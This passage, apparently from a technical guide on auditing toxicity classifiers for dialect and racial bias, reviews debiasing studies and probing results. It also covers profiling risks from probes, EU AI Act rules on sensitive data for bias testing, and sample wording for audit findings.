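Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used a stricter check. They trained five probes, including logistic regression, a tree-based model and three MLPs, on data set aside for the purpose. Most of the removal methods they compared failed to remove group information accurately. When they used one that worked better, the errors could become more unequal. These are their results for Adult, a dataset for predicting income from census records:

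| Training | AUC for income | Probe score for group | Error gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Same representations in both groups overall | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Same representations in both groups within each income label | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

Matching the two groups' representations overall widened the gap, because high incomes were more common in one group. Matching them only among people with the same label narrowed it. An exact match within each label would keep both groups' error rates equal even if high incomes later became more common in one group, but in practice the match is only approximate. On a dataset about crime in American communities, both methods widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. The study used tabular data and X-rays, not text.

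### Early attempts to repair toxicity classifiers

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied adversarial training to dialect in toxicity classifiers. They trained LSTM classifiers on the two collections of tweets that Sap and colleagues had examined. They tested each classifier on AAE tweets from the same collection and on a sample of Blodgett's AAE tweets, which they assumed to be harmless. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly labelled AAE tweets as offensive or abusive.

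| Training data | Test tweets | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger collection | Same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Larger collection | Blodgett's tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Smaller collection | Same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Smaller collection | Blodgett's tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Adversarial training helped on the larger collection but not on the smaller one, where annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic. That left only 49 harmless AAE tweets, so the rise in the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. Such lopsided labels also give a classifier little chance to learn what harmless AAE looks like. Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for AAE, so their results don't show whether the gap between dialects changed. Their evidence that the encoder lost dialect information was a fall in the adversary's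 own accuracy, the measure that Elazar and Goldberg had found unreliable.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares several repairs using RoBERTa and the larger collection. One, called debiased training, pairs the classifier with a small model that receives only dialect probabilities. The small model learns what dialect alone can predict, and the researchers discard it after training. Another keeps only the one-third of training tweets that are hardest for RoBERTa.

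The researchers also used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, then relabelled a tweet as harmless if a classifier classified its translation as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The last three columns below come from tweets by people who had reported their race.

| Training | False positive rate, AAE tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Difference (points) |
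|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Debiased training narrowed the difference between Black and white authors no more than discarding two thirds of the data at random. Training on only the hardest third of the data did better on AAE tweets but barely changed the difference between authors, so reducing dialect bias may do little to reduce racial bias. Relabelling did best on both measures, which supports the first repair in the worked example. However, the study did not probe the classifiers, so it can't show whether they encoded less dialect information or only used it less.

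The relabelling was a demonstration, and Zhou and colleagues warn against using it in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and can introduce toxic language. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators instead. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels, they agreed with 84% on average.

Iftimie and Zinn (December 2020, posted online in 2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tested Xia and colleagues' method and a similar one on RoBERTa. Adversarial training reduced accuracy at predicting dialect from 83% to below 35% in most cases, but the gap in false positives hardly changed. An accuracy below 35% on a two-way task does not show that the dialect information is gone. The adversary may be labelling nearly every tweet with the rarer dialect, or it may be swapping the two dialects, in which case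 reversing its answers would make it right more than 65% of the time.

When Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same mix of labels in training, the methods narrowed the gap in error rates, but partly by wrongly flagging more white-aligned tweets. An audit should therefore report both groups' error rates as well as the difference between them.

### Access, labels and profiling

An auditor needs a classifier's activations to probe it, and must also be able to run the later layers to edit those activations. Outside auditors often have only the scores. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on news comments after deliberately flipping some labels at different rates for different groups. It then used a limited number of queries to estimate how much better the classifier ranked comments for dominant groups than for marginalised ones. That estimate covers the first step of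 the audit. An auditor could probe an open classifier of the same design, but the results might not hold for the deployed one.

Probing also requires dialect or group labels. Labels inferred from wording are prone to the confounds that affect Blodgett's data, while asking users for their race means collecting sensitive information. Auditors can use matched pairs without asking users anything, but can't use them to measure error rates on the posts people actually write.

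The probe creates a risk because it is a working classifier of people's dialect or race. Elazar and Goldberg's probe on DeepMoji was 84.7% accurate for race labels. Anyone with the encoder and the probe could use them to profile users, and most of the people labeled as members of a group might not belong to it. If the probe were equally accurate for both dialects and 100 of 1,000 users wrote in AAE, it would correctly label about 85 users as AAE writers and wrongly label about 138 others as AAE writers. An auditor can reduce the risk by publishing only group averages, restricting access to the probe and deleting it after the audit.

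### What EU law allows

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) is about Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, which dealt with sensitive data for bias detection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that provision and inserted a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them. Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Article 4a lets all of them "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, but not sex or age. Article 4a doesn't mention dialect, but an auditor who uses dialect to infer race should assume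 that the rules apply.

The organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
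- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

For a dialect audit, the organisation has to explain why synthetic matched pairs are not enough, for example because it needs error rates on real posts. The ban on access by other parties may prevent it from sending labelled posts to an outside auditor, who might instead have to supply code for the organisation's staff to run. The deletion rule covers the data but doesn't mention a probe trained on it, so the audit plan should specify what happens to the probe.

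The National Law Review reports that before the amendment passed, the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to limit such processing to what is strictly necessary and to define its scope clearly.

Article 4a permits bias testing but doesn't require it. Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for possible biases and take measures against them, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but providers can already rely on Article 4a to prepare. A classifier that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but a content moderation classifier normally would not.

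The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the law. This helps a company that builds on someone else's encoder but gives no rights to an independent auditor.

### Wording the findings

In their abstract, Elazar and Goldberg infer from their probes that classifiers' decisions probably depend on demographic attributes, although their experiments did not test the decisions. To avoid this leap, an audit report should state separately what the probe predicted, what happened after the edit and how the errors differed. It should also name the test data, because how well a probe can recover a group depends on the dataset as well as the model, as Parikh and colleagues point out.

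For a positive result, the auditor in pattern A could write:

> On topic-balanced posts by new authors, a linear probe predicted dialect from layer 12 with an AUC of 0.82. Erasing this information reduced the false positive rate gap from 16 to 3 points, while erasing a random direction left it at 16. On these posts, the classifier uses dialect-related information, which increases false positives for AAE.

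For a confounded result:

> "A probe predicted dialect from layer 12 with an AUC of 0.81 on ordinary posts, but only 0.53 once we balanced topics. Probes trained on shuffled labels often score that high. We found no evidence that the layer encodes dialect beyond its correlation with topic. The 16-point gap in false positive rates remains and needs another explanation."

For an inconclusive result:

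> A probe predicted dialect from layer 12 with an AUC of 0.55 on 100 posts (95% interval 0.44 to 0.66). With so few posts, we would probably have missed a weak signal. We can't say whether the layer encodes dialect, and this result is not evidence that the classifier is fair.
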